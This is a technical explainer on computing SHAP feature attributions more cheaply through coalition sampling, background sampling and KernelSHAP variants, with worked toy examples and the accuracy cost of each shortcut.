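# Cheaper Shapley-value feature attribution: background sampling, feature grouping, asynchronous computation and their accuracy costs

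## SHAP values and why they are expensive

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) explains a single prediction of a machine-learning model. For example, when a credit model scores a loan applicant as risky, SHAP gives each input (income, existing debts, age and so on) a positive or negative number, and these numbers add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the model's average score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the method. It divides the difference among the inputs using the Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s for sharing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members.

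Shapley values take a lot of computation because each one depends on every subset of the features, and a model with 20 features has more than a million subsets. For each subset, the standard procedure runs the model once for every row of a reference dataset. In practice, people nearly always use a faster calculation, which may not give the values they wanted.

### The Shapley formula

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) explains the rule with a company whose daily profit depends on which employees turn up. If the profit is known for every possible group of employees, we can calculate how much it rises when one employee joins each group that lacks her. Her Shapley value is a weighted average of those rises.

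In SHAP the features play the part of the employees. The row whose prediction needs explaining is the *explained row*. A *coalition* is a subset of features that keep the explained row's values while the others count as absent, and the *value function* v gives the model's average output for each coalition. With N for the full set of d features and |S| for the number of features in coalition S, the attribution of feature i is

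$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The bracket is the gain from adding feature i to S. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i when all d features are put in a random order. So the Shapley value is also the average gain from adding feature i when features are added one at a time in random order. Many approximations use this interpretation because drawing a few random orders is far easier than listing every subset.

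Shapley proved that only one rule has all four of these properties: the shares add up to the total; two features with identical effects in every coalition get identical shares; a feature that never changes the value gets zero; and if one game is the sum of two others, each share is the sum of the shares in those two. The last property is very useful in computation because it allows an algorithm to explain a forest of decision trees one tree at a time, or a background dataset one row at a time, and then add up or average the results.

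### Filling in the absent features

Unlike a coalitional game, a machine-learning model requires a value for every input and usually has no way to represent an absent one, so SHAP has to substitute values for the features it leaves out.

The simplest stand-in is a single fixed row, often all zeros, but Chen and colleagues show that this can make attributions arbitrary. In their example, a linear model uses height, weight and gender to make a prediction for a man. If the dataset codes male as 0, gender gets an attribution of zero. If it codes male as 1, an otherwise equivalent model makes the same prediction, but gender gets −10 because zero now means female.

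The common remedy is to average over many stand-in rows, typically drawn from the training data. These rows are the *background data*. Write x for the explained row and z⁽¹⁾, …, z⁽ᴷ⁾ for K background rows. The *marginal value function* is

$$v(S)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f\bigl(x_S,\;z^{(k)}_{\bar S}\bigr)$$

where the features in S come from the explained row and all the rest come from background row k. Each term is the model's output on a hybrid row, part applicant and part somebody else. Many papers use the name "interventional" for the same function.

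The Shapley values of a model with three features can be worked out by hand. Let f = 2a + bc, let the explained row be a = b = c = 1, and let the background be one row of zeros. The three features form eight coalitions.

| Features kept | Hybrid row (a, b, c) | v |
|---|---|---|
| none | (0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 2 |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 0 |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 0 |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 2 |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 2 |
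| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 1 |
| a, b, c | (1, 1, 1) | 3 |

With three features, the weight in the formula is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. Adding a always raises the value by 2, so its attribution is 2. Adding b raises the value by 1 if c is already present and by 0 otherwise. The increase of 1 therefore occurs when S is {c} or {a, c}, so b's attribution is 1/6 + 1/3 = 0.5. By symmetry, c's attribution is also 0.5. The three attributions sum to 3, the difference between the prediction for the explained row and the prediction for the background row.

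Adding a second background row, (0, 1, 1), changes the attributions. Against that row alone, they are 2, 0 and 0, because b and c have the same values there as in the explained row. Marginal Shapley values are the average of the values computed against each background row separately, so using both rows gives 2, 0.25 and 0.25. These add up to 2.5 because the average prediction over the background is now 0.5 instead of 0. The model and the explained row have not changed, so the choice of background data is part of defining what the attributions explain, rather than a technical setting.

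### Marginal and conditional values

The two-row background also shows a weakness of the marginal approach. In both rows b equals c, yet evaluating the coalition {b} gives the model a hybrid row with b = 1 and c = 0, which never occurs in the data. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with a different value function, the *conditional* one, which averages the model's output over cases that match the explained row on the features in S. These averages are hard to estimate because few rows of a real dataset match on more than a handful of features. Lundberg and Lee therefore assumed that the features are independent, which turns the conditional function into the marginal one.

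Marginal and conditional attributions differ when features depend on one another. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model to predict five-year mortality from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference, leaving out body mass index. Body mass index therefore had a marginal attribution of zero, but its conditional attribution was nonzero because it correlates with features that the model uses.

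They concluded that the choice depends on the purpose. For rejected loan applicants, resetting the features ranked highest by marginal values lowered the predicted risk of default much faster than resetting those ranked highest by conditional values. In a simulated search for 40 causal genes among 1,000, the conditional ranking found more of them. The marginal function is the default in most model-agnostic software, and most of the literature on reducing the computation SHAP requires starts from it.

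### Counting model evaluations

The marginal value function makes the cost easy to count. Each explained row needs a value for every coalition, each value is an average over the background rows, and each term of that average takes one evaluation of the model on one hybrid row. So

**model evaluations = explained rows × coalitions × background rows.**

The toy example with two background rows takes 1 × 8 × 2 = 16 model evaluations. Some evaluations can be skipped, because the empty coalition has the same value for every explained row and the full coalition needs only the prediction itself, but these savings hardly matter beyond a few features. The running time is the number of evaluations multiplied by the time for one evaluation, so a large neural network takes longer than a small one for the same count.

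The middle factor, the number of coalitions, grows exponentially with the number of features. An exact answer needs all 2ᵈ coalitions, which means 1,024 for ten features, about a million for 20 and about a billion for 30. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts the practical limit for exact evaluation at around 20 features. Computation grows only in proportion to each of the other two factors, but they multiply the work the coalitions already require.

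In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) explained 9,000 rows of a credit dataset, using 100 background rows and 1,024 coalitions per explained row. The run required 921.6 million model evaluations and took about 24 hours on one NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre graphics processor (GPU). Even at nearly 10,700 evaluations a second, each explained row took almost ten seconds.

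This was an easy case because the dataset has only ten features, so 1,024 coalitions cover every subset. The calculation also used 100 background rows in place of the training set of 36,000. Using all 36,000 rows would have required about 332 billion evaluations, 360 times as many.

Total computing time also scales with the number of rows to explain, as Wang, Ragodos and colleagues (2024) found in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*. To test whether SHAP recovers the true relationships in data, they built 81 synthetic datasets and trained 22 models on each. For every model, they explained 100 test rows, each in its original form and in six altered versions. This came to roughly 1.25 million explanations, each taking 30 to 90 seconds.

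The SHAP stage took 27.6 days on an 80-core server running up to 30 processes in parallel. A single process would have needed about 827 days. Training all the models had taken about a week on an ordinary workstation. LIME, an older method that explains a prediction by fitting a simple linear model around it, explained the same rows in 0.05 days. Wang and colleagues say they sampled 100 test rows per model because running SHAP on entire test sets would have taken too long.

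### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

Researchers are unlikely to find an efficient exact algorithm that works for all models. *On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that, with independent features, computing SHAP values is as hard as computing the model's expected output, which is already intractable for logistic regression. For conditional values over an empirical dataset, the problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula, for which nobody knows an efficient method. The remaining options are to approximate the values or to exploit the structure of a particular type of model.

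KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP are the best-known examples of these two strategies. KernelSHAP, introduced by Lundberg and Lee in 2017, works for any model because it only needs the model's predictions on the rows it supplies. It estimates all the attributions together by fitting a weighted linear regression to a sample of coalitions. TreeSHAP, by Lundberg and co-authors, works only for decision trees and ensembles of them, such as random forests and gradient-boosted trees. *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles* (2017) set out the algorithm, which replaces the exponential sum with a polynomial-time pass through each tree. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) developed it further. TreeSHAP now has two versions. *Path-dependent TreeSHAP* uses training counts stored in the tree, and *background TreeSHAP* averages over an explicit background dataset.

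### What a shortcut can cost

Shortcuts differ in what they sacrifice for speed. The toy example, with its two-row background and correct SHAP values of 2, 0.25 and 0.25, is enough to show these differences.

**Sampling error.** An analyst could halve the work by picking one of the two background rows at random. The attributions would then be 2, 0.5 and 0.5 half the time, and 2, 0 and 0 the other half. Neither result is correct, but their average is, and the estimate converges to it with more draws. Sampling coalitions by drawing random feature orders behaves the same way. The variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders, so halving the typical error takes four times the computation. Sampling error can be detected by rerunning the procedure with a different random seed and seeing whether the attributions change.

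Suppose instead that the analyst replaces the two background rows with their mean, (0, 0.5, 0.5). This also halves the work, but it changes the quantity being computed. The attributions become 2, 0.375 and 0.375 on every run, because all eight coalitions are evaluated and nothing is sampled. More computation will not bring the last two closer to 0.25, because 0.375 is their exact Shapley value when the mean row is the background.

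Statisticians call the quantity a procedure aims to estimate its estimand, or *target quantity*. Hwang and colleagues apply this idea to background data, arguing that compressing the background defines a new value function and therefore new Shapley values. Whether the difference from the original values counts as an error depends on which question the user meant to ask. Repeated runs agree perfectly, which is easy to mistake for accuracy.

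**Some shortcuts reduce the work without losing accuracy.** For a linear model, the marginal Shapley value of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the explained row's value and the background mean, so the term 2a in the toy model gets 2 × (1 − 0) = 2 without any coalitions. TreeSHAP takes a comparable shortcut for tree models. Lundberg and colleagues report zero estimation variability for it, whereas model-agnostic sampling on their kidney-disease dataset, with 333 features, would have taken almost two days of processor time and still left some noise. Dividing the work among more machines also leaves the values unchanged, apart from rounding. These shortcuts either need more hardware or are limited to one type of model.

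A single method can lose accuracy in more than one of these ways. For example, compressing KernelSHAP's background changes the values it estimates, and evaluating only a sample of coalitions adds sampling error.

### Measuring the damage

Researchers usually measure the error of an approximate explanation against a *full-background reference*, which is the set of attributions computed with all the available background rows. This reference is not always exact. On a dataset with 16 features, Hwang and colleagues computed theirs from 1,024 of the 65,536 coalitions, so it had sampling error of its own.

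The simplest measure is the **mean absolute error**, the average absolute difference between the approximate and reference attributions over all features and explained rows. It is in the units of the model's output, so it means little unless the size of the attributions is also given. An error of 0.01 is minor if the leading feature has an attribution of 0.3, but serious if that attribution is 0.02.

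The **L2 distance** treats the two explanations of a row as points in space and measures the straight line between them:

$$\lVert\hat\phi-\phi\rVert_2=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{d}(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}$$

Some papers leave out the square root and report the squared distance. Either way, one large error increases the measure more than several small errors with the same total.

People tend to read explanations as ranked lists, so the order of the features matters more than their exact values. **Top-k agreement** sorts the features by the absolute size of their attributions and compares the first k in each explanation. Its simplest form is the fraction of features that the two lists share. Hwang and colleagues use the Jaccard distance, which is one minus the number of shared features divided by the number of distinct features in the two lists combined. For k = 3 it can take only four values: 0 if the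 sets match, 0.5 if one feature differs, 0.8 if two differ and 1 if all three do. It ignores order within the set.

**Rank-biased overlap** takes order into account. It computes the fraction of features that two rankings share in their top one, top two, top three and so on, then averages these fractions with weights that decrease down the list. A disagreement near the top therefore lowers the score more than one near the bottom, and identical rankings score 1.

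These measures can give very different results for the same pair of explanations. Suppose the reference attributions for a, b and c are 2.00, 0.26 and 0.24, and an approximate run returns 2.00, 0.24 and 0.26. The mean absolute error is about 0.013 and the L2 distance about 0.028, both small relative to an attribution of 2. But b and c have swapped places, so the top-2 lists share only one feature, and rank-biased overlap, with the weights that Hwang and colleagues use, drops to 0.89. Someone who needed the two main reasons for a decision would get a different second reason.

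## Sampling coalitions in KernelSHAP

KernelSHAP reduces computation by evaluating fewer coalitions. Shapley values are the solution to a regression problem with one data point per coalition, so an analyst can estimate them by fitting the regression to a sample of coalitions.

### Shapley values as regression coefficients

Suppose we give every feature a number φ and predict the value of a coalition by starting from v(∅), the average prediction over the background, and adding the numbers of its members. Usually no set of numbers reproduces all 2ᵈ values. The Shapley values are the numbers that come closest, in the sense that they minimise

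$$\sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\emptyset)-\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i\Bigr)^2,\qquad \mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}$$

under the constraint that the φ's add up to v(N) − v(∅), the prediction minus the baseline. The weight μ(S) is the "kernel" in the method's name. For the empty and full coalitions it is infinite, so the fit must match those two values exactly, and the constraint enforces this.

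The kernel depends only on the size of the coalition. With ten features it works out as follows.

| Coalition sizes | Number of coalitions | Weight of each | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 9 | 20 | 0.1000 | 39% |
| 2 and 8 | 90 | 0.0125 | 22% |
| 3 and 7 | 240 | 0.0036 | 17% |
| 4 and 6 | 420 | 0.0018 | 15% |
| 5 | 252 | 0.0014 | 7% |

The 20 coalitions in the first row are 2% of the total but carry 39% of the weight. The Shapley formula gives every coalition size equal influence, so individual coalitions matter most at the smallest and largest sizes, which have the fewest coalitions.

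In the toy model f = 2a + bc, with the row of zeros as background, all six coalitions between the empty and the full one have the same weight, 1/3. The best fit assigns 2 to a and 0.5 each to b and c, as before. It reproduces the values of {a} and {b, c} exactly and overshoots the other four by 0.5.

### Fitting the regression to a sample

When there are too many coalitions to evaluate them all, KernelSHAP draws a coalition size at random, with probabilities proportional to the total weight of each size, and then draws a random coalition of that size and evaluates it. It repeats this until the budget runs out. Since the draws already favour heavily weighted coalitions, the regression gives every draw equal weight, including repeated draws of the same coalition.

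*Shaping Up SHAP* (Kelodjou, Rozé and colleagues, 2023) gives the recommended budget as 2d + 2,048 coalitions for d features. This covers every coalition when there are up to 11 features, about half of them with 12, 0.2% with 20, and about two in a million with 30.

With a sample of only two coalitions, the toy model's attributions depend on which two are drawn. Drawing {a} and {b} gives a = 2 and b = 0, and the constraint forces c = 1. Drawing {b} and {c} gives 3, 0 and 0, while drawing {a, b} and {a, c} gives 1, 1 and 1. The constraint makes the attributions sum to 3 in every case, so checking their sum cannot show whether the sample was large enough.

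### Estimating the error

The original KernelSHAP had no error bars and no guidance on how many coalitions to use. Covert and Lee (2020) supplied both in *Improving KernelSHAP*. They started from the solution of the regression, which depends on two averages over coalitions. The matrix A records how often each pair of features appears together, and the vector b combines each coalition's membership with its value. KernelSHAP estimates both from the same sample, although A does not depend on the model and has a known exact value.

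Covert and Lee built a second estimator that uses the exact A and samples only b. They proved that it is unbiased, whereas they could prove only that the original converges to the right answer. But on four datasets, the unbiased estimator needed between 24 and about 1,270 times as many samples as the original to reach the same accuracy. The original's bias was negligible, and nearly all the error of both estimators came from variance.

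An additive model, in which no features interact, helps explain this. The original estimator fits such a model exactly with any sample that determines all the coefficients. The unbiased estimator combines a sampled b with an A that does not match the sample, so its estimates are noisy even for an additive model.

Mayer and Wüthrich (2025), in *Shapley Values*, later proved Covert and Lee's conjecture that the original estimator's error shrinks with the square root of the number of draws. They also showed that the estimator's average, and therefore its bias, is not well defined, because there is always a chance that a random sample fails to determine the coefficients, as {b} and {a, c} do in the toy example.

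Covert and Lee stop sampling when the ratio of the largest standard deviation among the attributions to the gap between the highest and lowest attributions falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For the original estimator, they calculate the standard deviation from separate estimates made on smaller batches during sampling. They also use the ratio to forecast how many coalitions are needed. If it is 0.03 after 1,000 coalitions, reaching 0.01 will take about 9,000 in total. In their tests, early forecasts were somewhat too high and improved as sampling went on.

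The R package kernelshap, which Mayer (2025) documents in *Kernel SHAP*, applies this rule with a default threshold of 0.005 and returns a standard error for every attribution. These standard errors measure only the error from sampling coalitions and exclude the additional error from using a small background sample.

A run can also meet the threshold and still rank features wrongly. With attributions of 2.00, 0.26 and 0.24, a threshold of 0.01 allows a standard deviation of almost 0.018, close to the difference of 0.02 between the last two.

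### Pairing each coalition with its complement

Covert and Lee also proposed paired sampling, in which KernelSHAP evaluates each coalition it draws along with the complement, the set of features missing from that coalition. On the same four datasets, pairing reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 2.5 to 14, with an average of nine. Most later estimators adopted it, but for several years nobody had a general explanation of why it worked so well.

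Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, supplied one. Any value function is the sum of an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement Sᶜ, and an even part, which stays the same:

$$v_{\text{odd}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)-v(S^c)\bigr],\qquad v_{\text{even}}(S)=\tfrac12\bigl[v(S)+v(S^c)\bigr]$$

Shapley values depend only on the odd part. Let S be a coalition without feature i, and let T be the set of all features outside S except i. Then T is the complement of S ∪ {i}, and T ∪ {i} is the complement of S. The even part has the same value for a coalition and its complement, so adding i to T changes it by the same amount as adding i to S, but with the opposite sign. The Shapley formula gives S and T equal weight, so the two changes cancel.

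Here are the two parts for the toy model.

| S | Sᶜ | v(S) | v(Sᶜ) | Odd part at S | Even part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | {a, b, c} | 0 | 3 | −1.5 | 1.5 |
| {a} | {b, c} | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| {b} | {a, c} | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| {c} | {a, b} | 0 | 2 | −1 | 1 |

The odd part equals −1.5, plus 2 if a is present, plus 0.5 if b is present, plus 0.5 if c is present. It is additive, and the coefficients of a, b and c are their Shapley values. The interaction from the product bc is entirely in the even part, which depends only on whether exactly one of b and c is present.

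Without pairing, this even part acts as noise. The coalition {b} on its own implies that b is worth 0, and {a, c} on its own implies that b is worth 3 − 2 = 1. These estimates are off by 0.5 in opposite directions, so a regression that includes both gives 0.5. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that, in general, pairing coalitions separates the regression into one fit to the odd part and another to the even part, and the second has no effect on the attributions.

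Pairing does not remove every error. For the model f = abc, again with a background of zeros, each feature should get 1/3. Pairing {a} with {b, c} and {b} with {a, c} gives 0.5 for a, 0.5 for b and 0 for c, because the odd part of a three-way product is not additive.

Pairing is also not guaranteed to help for a given number of evaluations. Mayer and Wüthrich prove that, in large samples, estimates from n pairs never have higher variance than estimates from n single coalitions, but n pairs take twice as many evaluations. With equal numbers of evaluations, pairing reduces variance only if the even part of the additive fit's residual contributes more variance than the odd part. This condition usually seems to hold. When Fumagalli and colleagues compared paired and unpaired versions of their estimator using 10,000 coalitions, the unpaired version was worse on every dataset.

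### When a small budget is already exact

For an additive model, KernelSHAP needs only d − 1 linearly independent coalitions, besides the empty and full ones. If features interact at most in pairs, as in the toy model, Mayer and Wüthrich show that d − 1 independent coalitions and their complements are enough. With 20 features, that is 38 coalitions instead of about a million. Boosted trees with at most two splits on any path have at most pairwise interactions.

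The result also provides a test. If different small paired samples give different attributions, the model must have interactions among three or more features.

The guarantee does not extend to models that are only partly simple. Mayer and Wüthrich gave a five-feature example where the first two features interact only with each other, while the other three interact in a more complicated way. Paired KernelSHAP with 100 random draws estimated the first feature's Shapley value as −0.859 instead of −0.815, because noise from the complicated part also affected the simple part.

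Permutation sampling adds features one at a time in a random order and then in the reverse order. With a single order, it got the first two features exactly right but gave the fourth 1.48 instead of 0.60. In a ten-feature example, it had less variance per draw than KernelSHAP, but each draw takes 20 evaluations and a KernelSHAP pair takes two. With the same number of evaluations, KernelSHAP had less variance.

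### Choosing and weighting the coalitions

Most implementations include the important coalitions deterministically and sample the rest. Olsen and Jullum (2024), in *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP*, describe how the Python SHAP library allocates a budget of 100 coalitions for ten features. Each coalition of size 1 or 9 has a probability of 0.0196 per draw, so it would appear about twice on average in 100 draws. The library therefore includes all 20 of these coalitions and gives them their exact kernel weights. Each coalition of size 2 or 8 would have an expected count of only 0.3 in the remaining 80 draws, so the library samples from all the remaining sizes. Including every coalition of sizes 2 and 8 would require a budget of 268.

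Mayer's R package uses a similar hybrid. By default, it evaluates every coalition for up to eight features. For 9 to 16 features, it evaluates all coalitions of the two smallest and two largest sizes, and for more than 16, only those of the smallest and largest sizes. In both cases, it samples from the remaining coalitions in rounds.

The weight of a sampled coalition still depends on how often it appears in the sample. Two coalitions of the same size should have equal weight, but one may appear three times and the other once. Olsen and Jullum replace the count with its expected value, given that the coalition appears at least once. They also pair the coalitions that contain exactly half the features, which version 0.46.0 of the library left unpaired.

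With both changes, KernelSHAP needed 5% to 50% fewer coalitions than the library's version to reach the same accuracy. The tests used conditional values, but the method also applies to marginal ones. The method removes the noise in the weights but still chooses coalitions at random.

*Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* (Musco and Witter, 2024) introduces Leverage SHAP, which changes the sampling probabilities. A leverage score measures how much a single data point can influence a regression. Musco and Witter found that the scores in this regression have a simple form, and that sampling in proportion to them draws every coalition size with equal probability. With ten features, sizes 1 and 9 together receive 22% of the draws instead of 39%, and the regression weights correct for the difference.

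On average, Leverage SHAP had about half the error of the SHAP library's KernelSHAP. The improvement was largest when there were many features relative to the budget or the coalition values were noisy.

Musco and Witter also prove that sampling a number of coalitions roughly proportional to d log d is enough, with high probability, to get close to the best possible regression fit. However, this guarantee is about the squared error of the fit. If strong interactions make even the best additive fit poor, a fit whose error is within a few per cent of the best can still produce attributions with considerable error.

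### Fitting interactions as well

*PolySHAP* (Fumagalli, Witter and Musco, 2026) also reduces the noise, by modelling the interactions that cause it. It adds products of features to the regression as extra terms and, after the fit, divides each product's coefficient equally among the features involved. In the toy model, bc has a coefficient of 1, so b and c get 0.5 each. The estimates converge to the true Shapley values whichever products the analyst includes.

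Fumagalli and colleagues prove that adding all the two-way products is pointless if the coalitions are paired, because ordinary KernelSHAP then returns exactly the same attributions as the second-order version. Any further gain has to come from three-way products, but with 60 features, including them brings the number of terms to 36,050. PolySHAP needs more coalitions than terms, and its regression time grows with the square of the number of terms.

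OddSHAP, the estimator in *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values*, keeps only the regression terms that can affect the Shapley values. It codes each feature as −1 if present and +1 if absent, and its terms are products of these codes. Swapping a coalition for its complement reverses the sign of odd-sized products but not even-sized ones. OddSHAP drops the even-sized products because terms that keep their sign under this swap don't affect the Shapley values. It then fits gradient-boosted trees to the coalition values and selects the strongest odd-sized interactions, allowing one regression term for every ten coalitions.

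Fumagalli and colleagues compared these methods on 30 predictions from each of eight models, using about 100 coalitions per feature. The table gives each method's mean squared error divided by Leverage SHAP's, so values below 1 are improvements. RegressionMSR, another recent estimator, fits boosted trees to the coalition values and then corrects for the trees' errors.

| Model (features) | Permutation sampling | PolySHAP, third order | RegressionMSR | OddSHAP |
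|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier (14) | 8.1 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| House prices (15) | 16 | 0.0009 | 0.04 | 0.0015 |
| Image classifier (16) | 3.4 | 1.09 | 0.29 | 0.37 |
| Breast cancer (30) | 3.4 | 1.25 | 9.4 | 0.13 |
| Synthetic IL60 (60) | 5.0 | – | 0.37 | 0.06 |
| Synthetic CG60 (60) | 5.6 | – | 3.0 | 0.25 |
| Health survey (79) | 5.6 | – | 0.39 | 0.09 |
| Crime rates (101) | 3.6 | – | 0.75 | 0.17 |

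These are squared errors, so 0.09 means the typical error is about 30% of Leverage SHAP's. OddSHAP had the best average rank, and its advantage was clearest with 30 or more features. On the two neural networks (the text and image classifiers), RegressionMSR was slightly better, and third-order PolySHAP was worse than Leverage SHAP.

A fixed design that assumes no interactions among five or more features had about a seventh of OddSHAP's squared error on the breast cancer model. On the two neural networks, where such interactions are common, its squared error was at least 35 times OddSHAP's.

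With fewer than ten coalitions per feature, OddSHAP cannot fit its regression, so it returns the Shapley values of the boosted trees instead, which may differ from the model's. Its running time, excluding model evaluations, grows with the cube of the coalition budget, and Fumagalli and colleagues recommend capping the number of interactions. Including too many of them also leads to overfitting.

### Letting earlier results guide the next draw

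All the methods so far draw coalitions without using the results of earlier evaluations. If the first hundred evaluations suggest that three features interact strongly and the rest hardly matter, the next hundred draws still treat all features alike. *ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) uses the results so far to choose the next pair of coalitions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty for every coalition not yet evaluated, and then evaluates the pair that should reduce the uncertainty about the Shapley values the most. Like OddSHAP, it models only the odd part of the value function.

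Rundel and colleagues tested ShapleyOG on 15 problems with 13 to 111 features. Fourteen of these allowed the full range of budgets, from 256 to 8,192 coalitions, and ShapleyOG had the lowest average error across them at every budget. It matched the accuracy of OddSHAP, the strongest competitor, with as few as half the evaluations. It did less well on some problems with 20 features or fewer, such as a language model with 14 and a forest-fire dataset with 13. Rundel and colleagues do not know which properties of these problems explain the weaker results.

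Choosing the coalitions also takes time. With 111 features, it took under a minute for 1,024 coalitions, but it took up to about 15 minutes for 8,192 coalitions on the larger problems. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how long each coalition takes to evaluate. When each evaluation took 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG was more accurate than every competitor for the same total time, but OddSHAP was faster at 0.01 seconds.

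Many tabular models evaluate coalitions too quickly to justify the overhead. In Hwang and colleagues' credit-data run, a coalition with 100 background rows took about 0.01 seconds. The overhead also recurs for every explained row, so one minute per row adds almost 17 hours to a batch of 1,000. Methods with a fixed sampling scheme can use the same coalitions for every row and do most of the regression computation once.

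### Repeatable explanations

Some users care more about getting the same explanation twice than about the size of the error. Kelodjou and colleagues explained one row of a dry bean dataset 20 times, using 200 coalitions each time, and kept the top four features from each run. The number of features that made the top four in every run, divided by the number that made it in at least one, was only 0.74.

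Their remedy, ST-SHAP, adds coalitions one layer at a time. Layer 1 contains all coalitions with one feature present or one absent, layer 2 those with two present or two absent, and so on. With 15 features, the first three layers contain 30, 210 and 910 coalitions. Given a budget of 1,200 coalitions, standard KernelSHAP completes two layers and draws the other 960 at random from layers 3 to 7. ST-SHAP also completes the third layer, which leaves only 50 random draws, all from layer 4. With a budget of 30, 240 or 1,150, ST-SHAP draws no coalitions at random, so every run gives identical results.

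When the budget ends on a complete layer, ST-SHAP has no sampling error, but it computes a quantity other than the Shapley value. Kelodjou and colleagues derive a formula for that quantity when only layer 1 is used. Each feature gets the average of two gains, one from adding it to the empty coalition and one from adding it last. The method then shifts all attributions by the same amount so that they add up to the right total.

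The shift can assign nonzero values to features that have no effect. Suppose the model is f = abc, the background is all zeros, and the data include a fourth feature that the model ignores. The average gains are 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which add up to 1.5 instead of 1. Subtracting 0.125 from each gives a, b and c 0.375 each and the irrelevant feature −0.125. The Shapley values are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0.

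The quality of layer 1's attributions varied widely on real data. On the Boston housing data, they explained an average of 98% to 99% of the variation in the exact SHAP values for all three types of model. For a random forest on credit-card data, they explained only 2%, barely better than giving every feature the same attribution, although they still ranked the features in moderately good agreement with the exact values. For a support vector machine on the dry-bean data, the average was slightly below zero.

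Layer 1 uses only 2d coalitions for d features and ran up to ten times faster than KernelSHAP did with its recommended budget. These coalitions give the exact Shapley values for models whose features interact at most in pairs.

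## Drawing fewer background rows at random

The number of model evaluations is also proportional to the number of background rows, so drawing 100 rows at random from a training set of 50,000 cuts the work by a factor of 500. Sampling rows adds error beyond that from sampling coalitions, and the usual formula for the standard error of a mean gives its size.

### One attribution per background row

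With m background rows, the marginal value function is the average of m simpler ones. Each of these, $v_k(S)=f(x_S,\,z^{(k)}_{\bar S})$, fills the absent features from background row k alone. The Shapley formula only adds and subtracts coalition values with fixed weights, so averaging the values first gives the same result as averaging the attributions afterwards:

$$\phi_i=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m}\phi_i^{(k)}$$

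Here $\phi_i^{(k)}$ is the attribution of feature i when row k is the entire background. *The Explanation Game* (Merrick and Taly, 2019) and *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) both proved this identity. The second paper used it to change DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks that had previously compared each explained row with a single row of feature averages.

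If the background rows are a random sample, the attribution is a sample mean. When every coalition is evaluated, its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}(\phi_i)=\frac{s_i}{\sqrt m}$$

where s is the standard deviation of the single-row attributions. In the toy model, b gets 0.5 against one background row and 0 against the other, so its standard deviation is 0.25.

Estimating the standard error takes no extra model evaluations, but the software has to keep the attributions for each background row. The R package kernelshap averages the predictions for each coalition before it fits the regression, which discards the variation between rows. A user can recover it by explaining the same prediction against each background row separately.

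Merrick and Taly drew background rows at random to explain a prediction of 210 rentals from a five-feature model of hourly bike rentals. With 100 background rows, the hour of the day had an attribution of −10, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. The first interval implies that the hour's attribution has a standard deviation of about 130 rentals across background rows, far larger than its average of about 3. Against more than 60% of the individual rows, the hour had the largest attribution of any feature, but its positive and negative values nearly cancelled in the average. Features whose attributions vary this much between rows need the most background rows.

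When coalitions are sampled too, the simple formula no longer accounts for all the error. Merrick and Taly therefore draw a new random feature order for each background row and estimate that row's attributions from it. The standard deviation of these estimates includes both sources of error, and dividing it by √m gives a valid standard error for the average. This does not work if all the background rows share one sample of coalitions, as in KernelSHAP, because the coalition error is then common to every row and does not show up in the standard deviation.

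### When two features swap places

Suppose two features both raise a prediction, and with the full training set as background, the first raises it by 0.01 more than the second. Computed against one background row at a time, this difference has a standard deviation of 0.2. Its average over 100 randomly drawn rows has a standard error of 0.2/√100 = 0.02, so the true difference is half a standard error above zero. If the average is roughly normally distributed, about 31% of samples of 100 rows will rank the two features in the wrong order.

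With 1,000 rows, the standard error is 0.0063 and the order is wrong in about 6% of draws. The last column of the table shows the chance that two independent runs give different orders.

| Background rows | Standard error | Wrong order | Two runs disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.028 | 36% | 46% |
| 100 | 0.020 | 31% | 43% |
| 200 | 0.014 | 24% | 36% |
| 500 | 0.009 | 13% | 23% |
| 1,000 | 0.006 | 6% | 11% |
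| 2,000 | 0.004 | 1% | 3% |

The calculation uses the spread of the difference between the two attributions, which can be much smaller than the spread of either one. In the toy model, the attributions of b and c both vary between 0 and 0.5 across background rows, but they are equal for each row, so they stay equal whichever rows are drawn.

The baseline also varies with the sample because it is the average prediction over the background. Any error in the baseline shifts the sum of the attributions by the same amount in the opposite direction. In the toy model, the attributions add up to 3 with the background row that gives a baseline of 0, and to 2 with the row that gives a baseline of 1. If a credit model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.15, a baseline from 100 rows has a standard error of 0.015, and so does the sum of the attributions.

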